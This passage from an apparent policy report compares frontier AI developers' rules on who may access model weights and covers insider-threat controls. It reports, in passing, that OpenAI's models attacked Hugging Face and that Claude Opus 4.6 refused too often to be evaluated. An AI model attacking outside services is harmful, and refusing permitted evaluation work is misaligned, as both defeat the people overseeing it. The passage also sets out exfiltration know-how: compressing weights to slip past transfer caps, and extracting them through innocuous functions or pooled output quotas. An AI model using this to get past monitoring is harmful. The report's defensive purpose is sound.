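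Anthropic's plan for itself at that threshold is mostly monitoring. It wants to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by insiders, including AI systems. It set January 1, 2027 as the target date for moving toward this "eyes on everything" state. In October 2026, it reported that it had built a prototype of its main research workflows under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as public targets that it will grade itself against, not hard commitments.

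The consequences of missing a security standard have become weaker. Version 3.4 contains no promise to delete weights or pause training whenever a standard is unmet. Anthropic will report significant changes in its safeguards, generally in its risk reports, published every three to six months. It promises to delay development only for models above the automated-research threshold, and only if it has a clear lead or all its relevant competitors can already make a strong case for safety. It says it remains free to pause at other times. It also commits to a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better and no more expensive, which could include a better access system.

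### Google DeepMind's rule and its framework

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published a principle more demanding than a rule that grants access by job function. Under this principle, people should have access only while they need it, and a team should review how they use it. The review is especially important because it applies to people with legitimate access, the group that Anthropic excluded from ASL-3 a month later.

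Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works differently. In version 3.0, which METR quotes, the company defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For each one it recommends a security level in line with RAND's scale:

| Capability that a model reaches | Recommended security level |
|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2 |
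| Help with cyberattacks | 2 |
| Harmful manipulation of people | 2 |
| Acceleration of AI research | 3 |
| Automation of AI research | 4, if the whole field adopts it |

RAND defines SL2 as security against professional but opportunistic attackers, and SL3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders. If Google DeepMind's levels match RAND's on this point, its framework does not call for security against insiders until a model can accelerate AI research. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would need only level 2. Anthropic's position on sophisticated insiders is similar, although Anthropic did cover employees without access.

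The security passages that METR quotes from the framework do not repeat the April principle. In them, Google DeepMind says it expects the measures behind each security level to change substantially as AI security research advances. The principle could still be one of those measures, so the two documents don't conflict. But a company can meet a security level in many ways, so the framework is weaker evidence that access ends when it is no longer needed.

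Google DeepMind's recommended security levels are not strict requirements. For a model that could be misused, the company can accept the risk if the weights have reached the recommended level or if it "otherwise" judges their security adequate. One example it gives is security that matches or exceeds what similar models receive, and another is a judgment that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. A developer could meet the first test with poor security if the whole industry protects its weights poorly.

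### OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

The other four companies' provisions, as METR quoted them in December 2025, may have changed since.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could open a new route. At High, OpenAI requires six groups of security practices, including access management, operational security, and auditing and transparency. These security controls must be in place during development, while safeguards against misuse by customers can wait until deployment. If a model reaches Critical or is forecast to reach it, OpenAI requires both during development, even if it never intends to release the model. OpenAI expected to revise the framework before it had a Critical model, so its 2025 rules for that threshold may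 not be the latest.

If OpenAI's safeguards fall short, its internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend stronger ones or different deployment conditions. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. The group can therefore object to weak access controls, but OpenAI's leadership can overrule it.

Microsoft comes closest to saying who may hold the weights. At the high-risk level, its example requirements include limiting access to the weights of its most capable models "other than for core research and for safety and security teams". This is broader than the "core research team" in Meta's 2025 framework, but it allows for security staff who need access to protect the weights. At this level, Microsoft also encrypts the weights and employs specialists to simulate theft, using outside firms where appropriate. Unlike Anthropic, it states without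 qualification that the measures should protect against insider threats as well as most cybercrime groups. It doesn't distinguish between insiders with and without access to the weights.

Microsoft is less definite about critical risk, for which it thinks the industry's security practices still need work. It says it would probably require tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how quickly data can leave networks that contain weights. The limits on data transfer would slow down even a thief with valid permissions.

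Amazon says engineers and data scientists must belong to a "Critical Permission Group", use a company-managed computer and confirm their identity with a hardware device before they can use the systems or data of any frontier model it develops on its own cloud. The quoted text doesn't cover how someone joins the group, which matters more than the device. Amazon also allows temporary, encrypted local copies of model data for experiments. Encryption protects such a copy from an outsider who steals the disk, but an employee who can decrypt it for an experiment can also read it for another purpose.

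Amazon promises further security measures once tests show that a model has passed a critical threshold for weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. These measures are meant to prevent unauthorized access to the weights and to the safeguards around the model. The threshold for automated research is high, because a model must be able to replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models.

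xAI makes a single broad claim. It says it has implemented security sufficient to stop "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing its critical model information. A disgruntled employee acting alone is a non-state actor, so on a literal reading xAI claims to stop the sophisticated insiders whom Anthropic excluded. But xAI doesn't mention insiders in that passage, and it probably had outside attackers in mind. It also takes measures against the large-scale copying of its models' reasoning, which is a limit on query access.

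METR records that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have conditions for halting both deployment and development, while Amazon and xAI have them only for deployment. This difference matters for access because a company that halts a launch still has the weights, and its employees may still be using them. Only a halt to development stops the company from producing a more capable model that it can't protect.

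Some smaller developers address access more directly than the largest ones. Cohere, a Canadian company, combines role-based permissions with time-limited ("just-in-time") access and says it restricts unreleased weights even more tightly. When a model shows frontier capabilities before deployment, NVIDIA limits access to its weights to "essential personnel", though only "initially". Magic, a US company that builds coding models, promises to compartmentalize its weights and training systems once it sees evidence of dangerous capability. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, defines four security levels, the top two of which address state-supported theft attempts.

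### Permanent rules and capability thresholds

Some of these rules apply regardless of test results, including Amazon's permission groups, xAI's claim about non-state attackers and Anthropic's ASL-2 rule on job roles. Others apply only when a model reaches a certain capability, as with ASL-3, OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's critical capability levels. Microsoft uses both, with baseline protection for any model that triggers an early round of capability testing and stricter limits at high risk.

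Suppose a developer needs three weeks to test whether a new checkpoint could help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer restricts access further only after a positive result, forty engineers might have the weights in the meantime, and some might have made copies. The developer could then cut access from forty people to five, but it would also have to find every copy. A permanent rule would have limited access from the first day, but it also has to suit harmless models, so the developer will probably make it loose enough not to slow down ordinary work.

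Developers have tried to narrow this gap by acting before they are certain that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI does this at its Critical threshold by using forecasts, and Anthropic, under version 2.2 of its policy, compared models during pre-training with models that already needed ASL-3. These methods depend on estimating well what a model will be able to do. Amazon's wording is less cautious, since its additional measures apply after it determines that a model has reached the threshold.

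Threshold rules also don't cover dangers that a company doesn't track. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for models that are unusually good at manipulating people, but OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon don't list manipulation among the risks that trigger stricter security. A highly manipulative model at one of those three companies would get only the protection the company gives all its models, unless it was also dangerous in another way.

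Permanent rules are vague about how strong the protection should be. Tying access to job roles, for example, doesn't establish how hard the weights should be to steal. Threshold rules are usually clearer about which attackers to defend against but less clear about who should have access. A developer would do best to combine the two, with time-limited access for every unreleased model and tighter limits on the number of people with access as the danger grows. Among the larger companies, Microsoft's written policy comes closest to this, but the parts that METR quotes do not mention time limits.

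The law is moving toward permanent rules. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. This requirement has no capability threshold of its own. The EU's Code of Practice similarly calls for adequate security throughout a model's life. To comply with the California law, Anthropic has published a separate framework that covers how it protects its weights. But the law lets developers choose their own practices, so it doesn't by itself require them to limit access by role or time.

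The table compares the six developers' policies. Anthropic's entry reflects version 3.4 and the ASL-3 protections it maintains, and the others reflect the policies as METR quoted them in December 2025.

| Developer | Who may have weight access | What triggers stricter limits | Attackers in scope | If the standard is not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No group named in version 3.4; ASL-2 tied access to job roles | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons; higher thresholds for novel weapons and automated research | Under ASL-3, most attackers, but not insiders with access to systems that process weights | Reports significant changes; promises delay only for highly capable models and in certain competitive situations |
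| OpenAI | People permitted under its access management practices | High or Critical capability, including forecasts of Critical | Not specified by class in the quoted text | Advisory group recommends changes; leadership decides and may accept the remaining risk |
| Google DeepMind | People who need it, while they need it (April 2025 principle) | Critical capability levels | Follows RAND's scale, from level 2 to level 4 | May proceed on misuse risks if it judges security adequate on other grounds |
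| Microsoft | Core research, safety and security teams, for the most capable models at high risk | High or critical risk, above a baseline | Most cybercrime groups and insiders at high risk | Has conditions for halting deployment and development |
| Amazon | Members of the correct permission groups | Critical capability thresholds | Not specified by class in the quoted text | Has conditions for halting deployment only |
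| xAI | Not specified in the quoted text | None for weight security in the quoted text | Motivated non-state actors | Has conditions for halting deployment only |

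## Deciding which staff need the weights

A company that limits weight access by job function still has to decide whose job requires it, and the published policies mostly don't cover that decision. The company can make it in six steps, most of which RAND recommends in some form within its first three security levels.

### A procedure for assigning access

The company starts by listing every copy of the weights, including checkpoints, backups, helpful-only versions and compressed versions, and where each one is stored. This can be difficult because researchers may copy weights to other servers to work on them. At SL2, RAND expects a company either to block unauthorized copies or to search its network for them regularly. At SL3, researchers cannot make extra copies themselves.

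The company then lists the tasks that use those copies, such as restarting a training run after a crash or converting a model to run on a new chip. Tasks are more useful than job titles, since "research engineer" might describe two hundred people, few of whom ever open a weight file. The list should include automated jobs too, because anyone who controls a program's account can do whatever that program can do.

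Each task should get the weakest access it needs. The weakest is querying the model, followed by starting a fixed job, such as fine-tuning, that a program carries out. Stronger kinds let people run their own code on the weights with a limit on how much data can leave, read the weights freely inside an isolated network, or make new copies. At SL3, RAND limits these three to 100, 50 and 20 people respectively. It offers its security levels as rough benchmarks and doesn't adjust the limits for company size.

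Every request also needs a named approver, who should understand the task but gain nothing from approving it, so a team leader with a deadline is a poor choice. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes an internal service, AccessManager, that sends each request to the approvers named in the policy for that resource. Access to research storage containing weights requires more than one approval. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists this requirement among the protections for unreleased weights.

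Access should have an expiry date, as it does in OpenAI's system for sensitive resources, so that forgotten permissions lapse. Anyone renewing access should have to give a current reason. Reviews of how people use their access, which Google DeepMind promised in 2025, would also show who asked for weights and never opened them.

Finally, the company removes access when a person leaves or changes role. The personnel system should trigger this automatically, since the old manager has no reason to think about it and the new manager may not know what the person can open. Under RAND's SL2, the security team tracks which people, devices and programs can reach which resources, and frequently removes permissions that are no longer needed.

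### Six jobs

The table applies the procedure to six typical jobs. The assignments are illustrative, and a real company would divide the work differently.

| Job | Work on the model | Weakest access that is enough | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining engineer | Starts, watches and restarts training runs | Fixed jobs; direct reading only to trace a fault | End of the run; two days for a fault |
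| Interpretability researcher | Studies what happens inside the model as it computes | Own code on the weights, with limited output | End of the project |
| Safety evaluator | Tests for dangerous abilities and weak refusals | Queries to several versions, including helpful-only ones; fixed fine-tuning jobs | End of the test |
| Inference engineer | Makes the model run faster and more cheaply | A dummy model for most work; real weights for the final conversion | Two days |
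| Product manager | Tries out the model's behavior | Queries to the release candidate | Launch or change of role |
| Executive | Decides on training, security and launch | Queries, if any | Change of role |

The training program does nearly all the reading and writing of the weights. Even the pretraining engineer, who seems to have the best claim to them, needs to see them herself only when something goes wrong, for example when a faulty chip corrupts part of a checkpoint. Faults also happen at night, so a few on-call engineers may need standing access, which the company could rotate with the on-call schedule.

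A safety evaluator needs only query access to run jailbreak tests. Meta ran the same tests on Muse Spark and on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose weights it doesn't have. Refusals were a bigger obstacle than the lack of weights. Meta left Claude Opus 4.6 out of its comparison of chemical and biological capabilities because the model refused too often. An evaluator inside the developer can query a helpful-only version instead, which still doesn't let her copy the weights.

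An inference engineer can do most of her work on a dummy model, which has the same structure as the real one but random numbers for weights. It runs at about the same speed, though its answers are nonsense. She needs the real weights to check that her changes haven't made the answers worse, and to produce the version customers will use. Setting up that version in a new data center means making a full copy of the weights. At SL3, RAND requires several people to approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

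Seniority is a bad reason to give someone access to the weights, because executives rarely need it and their accounts are obvious targets. An executive can approve a copy of the weights without being able to make one. Product managers have no use for the weights either.

Interpretability researchers are the hardest case, because their work depends on the model's internal numbers and they often can't say in advance which ones they will need.

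### What time limits save

Suppose, as an illustration, that 300 people at a developer have standing access for a full year. Together they have 300 × 365 = 109,500 person-days of access. If the company keeps standing access for 25 people and gives each of the other 275 ten grants of two days, the total is:

25 × 365 + 275 × 10 × 2 = 9,125 + 5,500 = 14,625 person-days

That is 87 percent less, although everyone can still get access. Most of the remaining person-days come from the 25 people with standing access. Moving 15 of them to the same temporary grants would remove another 5,175 person-days, almost as many as ending access for all 275 people without standing access.

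Person-days are a good measure of the danger from stolen accounts. On an average day, about 40 of the 300 accounts could open the weights. An outsider who broke into one of the others would have to wait or request access, and an approver might notice the request.

Time limits on access do little to stop a patient insider, who can wait for her next grant of access, unless the company also makes the weights hard to copy. Copying one terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second network takes a little over two hours, so a two-day grant is more than long enough.

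### Why the number of people matters

If each person with access independently has a 0.1 percent chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 26 percent for 300 people and 2.5 percent for 25. For RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20 people, it is about 10, 5 and 2 percent. The limit of 20 applies to people who can make copies, the most dangerous ability, so that group is the least likely to include someone who misuses access.

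The 2.5 percent figure applies only if nobody outside the group of 25 can get the weights. In the example with temporary grants, all 300 people still have access at some point, so the figure stays near 26 percent if insiders are willing to wait for access. To lower it, the company has to move the other 275 people to tools that don't give them a copy.

The 0.1 percent rate and the independence between employees are both assumptions. A round of layoffs or a bitter dispute about the company's direction can affect many employees at once. If the average rate stays the same, such shared causes make it less likely that anyone misuses access but more likely that several people do so together. In the extreme case, either everyone with access misuses it or nobody does, and the chance of misuse is 0.1 percent however many people have access. Requiring two people to approve each copy would then be useless,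 because both would be taking part in the theft.

The calculation also assumes that each person's risk stays the same as the group shrinks, but a shorter list makes it easier for spies to choose whom to approach. RAND describes how capable adversaries train people to become strong candidates for sensitive roles before they apply. Others recruit existing employees using a false identity and a story that fits the employee's beliefs. If such efforts raised each person's chance of misuse to about 1.2 percent, 25 people would be as risky as the original 300. A twelvefold increase seems large, so shrinking the group probably still reduces the risk, though by less than calculated.

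RAND notes that a large portion of insider risk comes from employees who mean no harm but make mistakes or have poor security habits. Better vetting does little about this, but limiting access reduces the number of people who can make such mistakes.

Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls sharply, for example to the "low tens". Others thought such a reduction unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

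### Whether strict limits stop development

Meta is on the skeptical side of this dispute, at least for models it rates as critical risk. In its 2026 framework, it writes that strictly limiting access to those models' weights is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", which needs "broader team interaction with the model".

Safety evaluators and product managers interact with the model all day without holding its weights, and a pretraining engineer can train it for weeks without opening a weight file. Meta treats the need to interact with the model as a need for access to its weights. Meta is right if it means a near-total lockdown, because hundreds of people couldn't continue building the model if only a few experts could use it in any way.

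The framework provides for both restricted access and development at critical risk, which implies that some restriction is compatible with development. Meta already divides its staff in a similar way for another purpose. It withholds certain safety tests from the teams that train the model so that the training doesn't become tailored to the tests.

Time-limited access would meet part of Meta's objection, but it would take staff time. The example above involves 2,750 grants a year, or about eleven per working day. If each took fifteen minutes of staff time, the total would be under 700 hours, less than half of one person's working year. Delays would take up more time. If every request held someone up for half a day, the company would lose 1,375 working days a year, or the work of five or six people out of 300. That is a significant loss, but a company could continue developing its model. The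 estimate is less reassuring for a critical-risk model if nearly everyone needs direct access in the same few weeks.

Tools that let people work on weights without copying them would meet more of the objection. RAND describes three designs for SL3:

- Staff use services that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. For fine-tuning, one service takes inputs and returns the results of the model's last layer. A second takes corrections to those results and passes them back through the model.
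- Staff run any code they like on a secure server, which limits the data that can leave it.
- Staff read the weights freely in a room with an isolated network, and guards keep storage devices from entering or leaving. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work, but expensive and hard to scale.

Certifying a service requires care, because someone could obtain all the weights by repeatedly calling a harmless-looking function that returns one at a time.

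RAND's example limits on output are inconsistent. RAND suggests that all output combined might stay below 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, but also that a researcher could have a monthly quota of one gigabyte and that 50 accounts might have quotas. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 80 years to remove a one-terabyte model, but 50 working together could do it in 20 months and would remove 60 percent in the first year. They could remove a compressed copy sooner, since RAND warns that models still perform decently with only four bits per weight. A developer that uses quotas should therefore also limit total output.

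RAND concludes that restricted interfaces can "significantly" ease the conflict between security and productivity. OpenAI has since given some evidence of how tighter security can hinder research, although it was tightening security for a somewhat different reason. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes OpenAI made after its models attacked Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. The company isolated model-written code, cut internet connections and reduced standing privileges in its research environment. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

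Some Astra training and testing continued under the new rules, while a significant number of jobs remained paused until OpenAI could move them to environments that met the standard. Much of the disruption probably came from isolating AI agents, and OpenAI doesn't say how many employees lost access to weights. Still, OpenAI tightened security around a model that might be critically dangerous and continued part of its work. This supports Meta's view that strict security is slow and expensive, but "incompatible" is too strong a word for what happened.

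### The cost to safety research

Restricting access to the weights also makes work harder for people who study whether models are safe. RAND acknowledges that none of its three designs would allow popular software for debugging and interpretability research, because that software gives users full access to the weights. A company that adopted SL3 would have to rebuild those tools or move the people who use them into isolated rooms.

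Limits on output are especially awkward for interpretability research. Suppose a model represents each token (a word or part of a word) at each layer as 10,000 numbers of two bytes each. Each reading takes up 20 kilobytes, so a monthly quota of one gigabyte allows 50,000 readings, but a single experiment may need millions. A researcher can avoid most of the problem by analyzing the readings on the secure server and taking out only the results. But she then has to know what to look for before she starts, and interpretability researchers often find things by browsing the readings.

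The company can reduce this drawback by deciding which teams get access first. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work when it moved jobs to its new environments. Otherwise, safety researchers could easily end up waiting behind product teams with launch dates, and the company would know less about its model in the months when it most needs to.

Approvers can also misuse their position. A manager who wants to launch a model on time has a reason to refuse access to a researcher who might find a fault in it, and can use security as an excuse. The company could have the security team decide these requests, require written reasons for a refusal and let the researcher appeal.

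### How access rules fail

Companies often define roles too broadly. RAND's SL1 calls for least privilege but assigns access through a few predefined roles, such as engineering and human resources. At SL2, the people with access to sensitive assets include the "full relevant development team". These levels can be this loose because RAND does not design them to stop insiders. At a frontier developer, a role this broad might give hundreds of engineers access to the weights on their first day. The company can find unneeded access by comparing the people who have permission with those who have used it in the past three months.

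Permissions also build up as people change jobs. An engineer who moves from pretraining to inference and then to product work may keep all three sets, because each new team adds permissions and nobody removes the old ones. Expiry dates solve this only if the company applies them everywhere. OpenAI had described expiring permissions for its most sensitive resources, yet in 2026 it found standing privileges that it could reduce in its research environment. These may have belonged to programs or covered less sensitive systems, which are easy to leave out of a rule written for people and weights.

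Forgotten copies can undo the rest of the procedure, and compressed ones are especially easy to miss. If an engineer reduces a model from sixteen bits per weight to four for a quick experiment, the new file is a quarter of the size and may have a different name, so a search for the original won't find it. The company should record each new copy when someone makes it, along with its owner and deletion date.

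Some exceptions to the approval process are necessary. If the model stops working for customers overnight, an engineer may need the weights before anyone can approve her request. The company should end such emergency access within hours and ask her afterwards what she did. The danger is that she keeps the permission in case it happens again, or that her team starts calling ordinary work an emergency. If more people get the weights through exceptions than through normal requests, the company has probably misjudged which tasks need them and should review its list of those tasks.

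## Enforcing the limits and detecting insider misuse

Once a developer has decided who needs the weights, its systems have to refuse everyone else, and someone has to notice if an approved person misuses the weights. No single control does both, so developers combine controls that cover different failures. For example, a hardware key stops an outsider who has learned an employee's password, but it doesn't stop the employee from misusing their own access.

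### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for judging such combinations, SL1 to SL5, comes from RAND's 2024 study. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and abilities. It also listed 38 methods of getting at model weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws to bribery and military force. Attackers had already used most of these methods against real systems. For each method, experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely each class was to succeed in a single operation against an average technology company. RAND generally put a protective measure in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it prevents.

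| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | The most capable states in their standard operations, which each can run more than 100 times a year | 4 |
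| SL5 | The handful of operations to which those states give top priority | 8 |

SL2 does not cover insider threats, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates at SL3 because defending against either costs about the same. The defenses overlap only partly, so a company could spend what SL3 costs and still be weak against its own staff.

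The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but not on those for the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND also warned that its ratings might be too low, because national security experts said the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew about never became public.

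### Copies, accounts and machines

Keeping fewer copies of the weights reduces the risk that someone finds a poorly protected one. RAND counts extra, less secure copies as a separate route to the weights, because strong security elsewhere doesn't protect them. At SL2, weights stay on servers and off laptops. At SL3, they stay in a small number of centrally managed locations, on machines that aren't used for less secure work.

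Encrypting stored weights protects them from someone who gets the disk but not the key, so the company has to guard the key as carefully as it would otherwise guard the weights. RAND's SL2 requires a key management system so that keys aren't left in readable files. At SL5, RAND rules out any backup method of recovering a key. That removes one way for a thief to get the key, but if the company loses the key, it also loses that copy of the model.

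A hardware key is a small device that an employee plugs in or taps to confirm a login. It protects against stolen passwords and fake login pages because a password alone is no longer enough to log in. At SL2, employees must use one for every sensitive action, or at least for any that comes more than about a minute after the last confirmation. RAND also counts changes to security settings as sensitive actions. This matters because someone who can change the access rules can give themselves access.

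Rules on approved devices and software guard against an authorized person logging in from a compromised machine or unknowingly running a harmful program. The strictest public version comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose working groups include security engineers from AI companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, describes "weight enclaves", the only part of a developer's network where programs can reach the weights directly. Nothing runs in an enclave unless the company has tested it and added a digital signature, which lets the machine check that nobody has changed the program since. Researchers can't run commands there interactively. An interpretability researcher would have to submit each new analysis for testing and signing, which would make it very slow to browse a model's internal numbers.

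Separating networks limits how far an intruder can get after breaking into something less important, such as an office computer. In the task force's design, the whole development network is disconnected from the outside, and the enclaves are also isolated from the rest of that network. AI agents can write and run experiments in confined environments on the wider network, outside the enclaves. Most of the company's programmers can therefore keep working quickly, and the restrictions mainly slow down people whose code needs the weights.

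### Limits on outbound data

A cap on how fast data can leave protects the weights even after other controls have failed. It works because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights) at two bytes each takes up two trillion bytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time needed to send it out depends on the speed of the connection:

16 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

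16 trillion bits ÷ 10 million bits per second = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days

At the faster speed, the transfer could finish before anyone had read the alert. At the slower speed, a security team that checked outbound traffic once a week would catch the transfer with at most 38 percent of the file copied. But a thief who first compressed the model to four bits per weight would need only 4.6 days at that speed, so the transfer could finish between weekly checks. A developer should set the cap according to the size of the smallest usable version of the model and how long its staff take to react.

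RAND's experts disagreed sharply about these caps. Some said the caps were extremely useful and needn't hinder legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and very harmful to it. Both sides have a point, because the effect depends on the work. Sending text takes little bandwidth. If a model writes 100 tokens per second at about four bytes each, one user needs 3,200 bits per second. A connection of 10 million bits per second can then serve about 3,000 people at once, which is plenty for a company's own staff before launch.

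A public service with a million simultaneous users would need to send 3.2 billion bits per second. At that rate, someone could extract the full weights in about 83 minutes. The developer could divide the service into about 320 clusters, each with its own cap, but each cluster would need its own copy of the weights. Tight caps on a large service therefore conflict with keeping few copies, but this conflict doesn't arise before launch, when there are few users.

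Training across several sites is harder still, because the sites exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues would keep each enclave inside one building and require staff to carry larger transfers on encrypted storage devices. They acknowledge that this may make training across distant data centers infeasible.

Anyone who controls the server can bypass a cap set in its software, so RAND's SL4 calls for limits built into hardware.

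### Approval by two people

Multi-party authorization requires at least two people to approve a sensitive action, such as copying the weights. It protects against a single dishonest employee and against an outsider who has taken over one account.

The earlier calculation of headcount risk assumed that each person with access has an independent 0.1 percent chance of being willing to misuse it in a given year. If a theft needs two willing people, the chance that a group of *n* contains at least two is:

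1 − 0.999ⁿ − *n* × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹

The middle term is the chance that nobody is willing, and the last is the chance that exactly one person is.

| People with access | At least one willing | At least two willing |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 26% | About 4% |
| 25 | About 2.5% | About 0.03% |

The second approval cuts the risk by a factor of seven in the large group and by more than 80 in the small one, so it is a poor substitute for reducing headcount and works much better when combined with it.

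The figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because two dishonest employees still have to find each other, and one of them has to be the approver for the other's request. A thief who approaches a colleague risks being reported. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce guidance in which NIST, the US standards agency, suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. Their own draft also requires at least one of the two people to be a weight custodian, someone who has passed the strictest vetting.

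In another respect, the figures are too optimistic, because they assume that an honest approver always refuses a bad request. If approvers approve one bad request in ten, and each willing employee tries once, the chance that at least one of 300 people succeeds alone is about 3 percent. Carelessness would then be almost as dangerous as collusion. Approvers are more likely to be careless if they see dozens of routine requests a day, so a company should require second approvals only where they matter. It should also require them for changes to the approval system, or one administrator could switch the system off.

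### Confidential computing

While a model runs on an ordinary server, its weights are readable in memory, so an administrator of the machine or an intruder with the same privileges could copy them. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except inside protected hardware.

Thiergart and colleagues describe a design in which the protected hardware is the AI accelerator, the specialized chip that does the computing. When the chip starts up, it records which software it has loaded and signs that record with a key built into the hardware. The system that holds the weights checks the signature and sends them only if the chip is genuine and running approved software. The chip decrypts the weights internally and re-encrypts any data before the rest of the server can reach it. A cloud company's technician could then repair the server without being able to read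 the weights.

Confidential computing doesn't protect the weights from the approved software itself. If that software has a function that outputs weights, the chip will run it. A dishonest employee who can get a program signed is therefore still a threat, and so is a set of individually approved operations that together release more than anyone intended. Thiergart and colleagues say current products don't prevent such combinations. One remedy they suggest is to allow only operations that the developer has checked both individually and in combination.

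The hardware also has gaps. According to the same draft, the memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a secure area in the server's main processor rather than being controlled by the accelerator itself, and commercial designs aren't guaranteed to withstand physical attacks. Chip makers need years to add such features, so developers have to request them long before buying the chips. In 2024 RAND judged the technology not yet ready for production, but its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right strategic next step.

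### Logs and unusual behavior

Logging helps the company detect thefts that the earlier controls fail to prevent, and it may discourage insiders who know that the company records their actions. At RAND's Security Level 1 (SL1), the company records which account opened the weights and when. SL2 requires logs that people can add to but not edit, so that an intruder can't erase the evidence. SL3 adds regular checks by staff, software that looks for unusual behavior, and honeypots, which are decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to open.

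Anomaly detection compares each action with what is normal for that account. For example, an account that normally reads one checkpoint after a training job crashes would stand out if it read twelve old checkpoints on a Sunday. The method works worst for people whose ordinary work resembles theft, such as an inference engineer who copies weights to new data centers. Comparing the log with her approved requests works better. If she had permission to copy one model to one location, any second copy is suspicious, even if copying weights is normal for her account.

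Alarms are also mostly false when misuse is rare. If the software wrongly flags 1 percent of employees each month, it would produce 36 false alarms a year among 300 people, while the assumed rate of 0.1 percent a year implies 0.3 real cases. That is 120 false alarms for each real case, even if the software catches every thief. The ratio is the same for 25 people, but the security team would have only three false alarms a year and could investigate each one thoroughly. The team should therefore ask questions about an alarm before accusing anyone.

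Detection is useful only if someone can act on it. RAND's SL2 calls for qualified staff to be available at all hours. Even they are too slow if someone can transfer the weights out in 27 minutes, so a company with fast outbound connections has to block suspicious transfers automatically. At SL4, RAND adds a delay so that someone can review a transfer, and uses hardware to protect the logs.

### What an insider threat program involves

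The 2023 commitments included "robust" insider threat detection programs but did not describe them. Such a program has to cover careless mistakes as well as theft. One official US definition of insider risk, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), includes harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly".

NIST's guidance, which the SL5 Task Force uses, describes a team that draws on several departments and reports to a named senior official. The team combines technical evidence, such as access logs, with personnel records. In the task force's draft, its members come from information security, personnel security, legal affairs, human resources and building security. Each may hold only part of the evidence. For example, the security team might see an engineer open an unusual number of files, while only her manager knows she has resigned.

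The draft assigns every position in the company one of five sensitivity levels for vetting, based on its access to the weights and to critical systems. All employees complete a disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At the top two levels, the company also interviews employees and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

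Employees' obligations also increase with the level. From level 3, they must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At level 4, they must also give notice of travel, and level 5 adds restrictions that continue after they leave. Monitoring ranges from occasional criminal record checks to close observation of everything a weight custodian does on the protected systems. If warning signs appear, the company can suspend an employee's access while it investigates.

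Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is "inherently limited". A company can't search government intelligence files, and they think it may need help from the state to meet SL5. Government vetting can also fail, and RAND cites Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. Vetting probably screens out some unsuitable people, but a company would be unwise to treat it as a reason to give more people access.

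### The effect on staff

An insider threat program collects private information about people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. NIST warns that using personnel records could raise significant privacy concerns and advises companies to involve lawyers and privacy officials. Rules on foreign contacts and travel are likely to burden employees with family abroad far more than their colleagues.

The records can also become a security problem. RAND mentions that hackers based in China used a login stolen from a subcontractor to obtain tens of millions of clearance forms from the US government's personnel office. An AI company that gathered similar forms would hold a list of its most important employees along with their debts, relatives or past mistakes. A foreign intelligence service could use that list to choose whom to approach. The company should collect only the information it will use and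 store it as carefully as the weights.

Monitoring can damage trust, especially among employees who disagree with the company. NIST says there is compelling evidence that some insider crimes follow a pattern of disgruntled behavior or conflict with colleagues. But a researcher who keeps objecting to a launch on safety grounds may fit that pattern. If she thinks her objections will put her on a watch list, she may stop making them, and the company will lose a warning it needs. A company can reduce this danger by monitoring the systems that hold weights, leaving private messages alone, and keeping managers from using the monitoring program to settle disputes.

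RAND's SL3 requires a company to tell employees that it monitors their interactions with the weights, which is fairer than monitoring them secretly and more likely to deter a thief. SL3 also includes a program for reporting security risks. Employees often notice things that software can't, but they will report a colleague only if they expect the company to treat that person fairly.

### What insiders have taken

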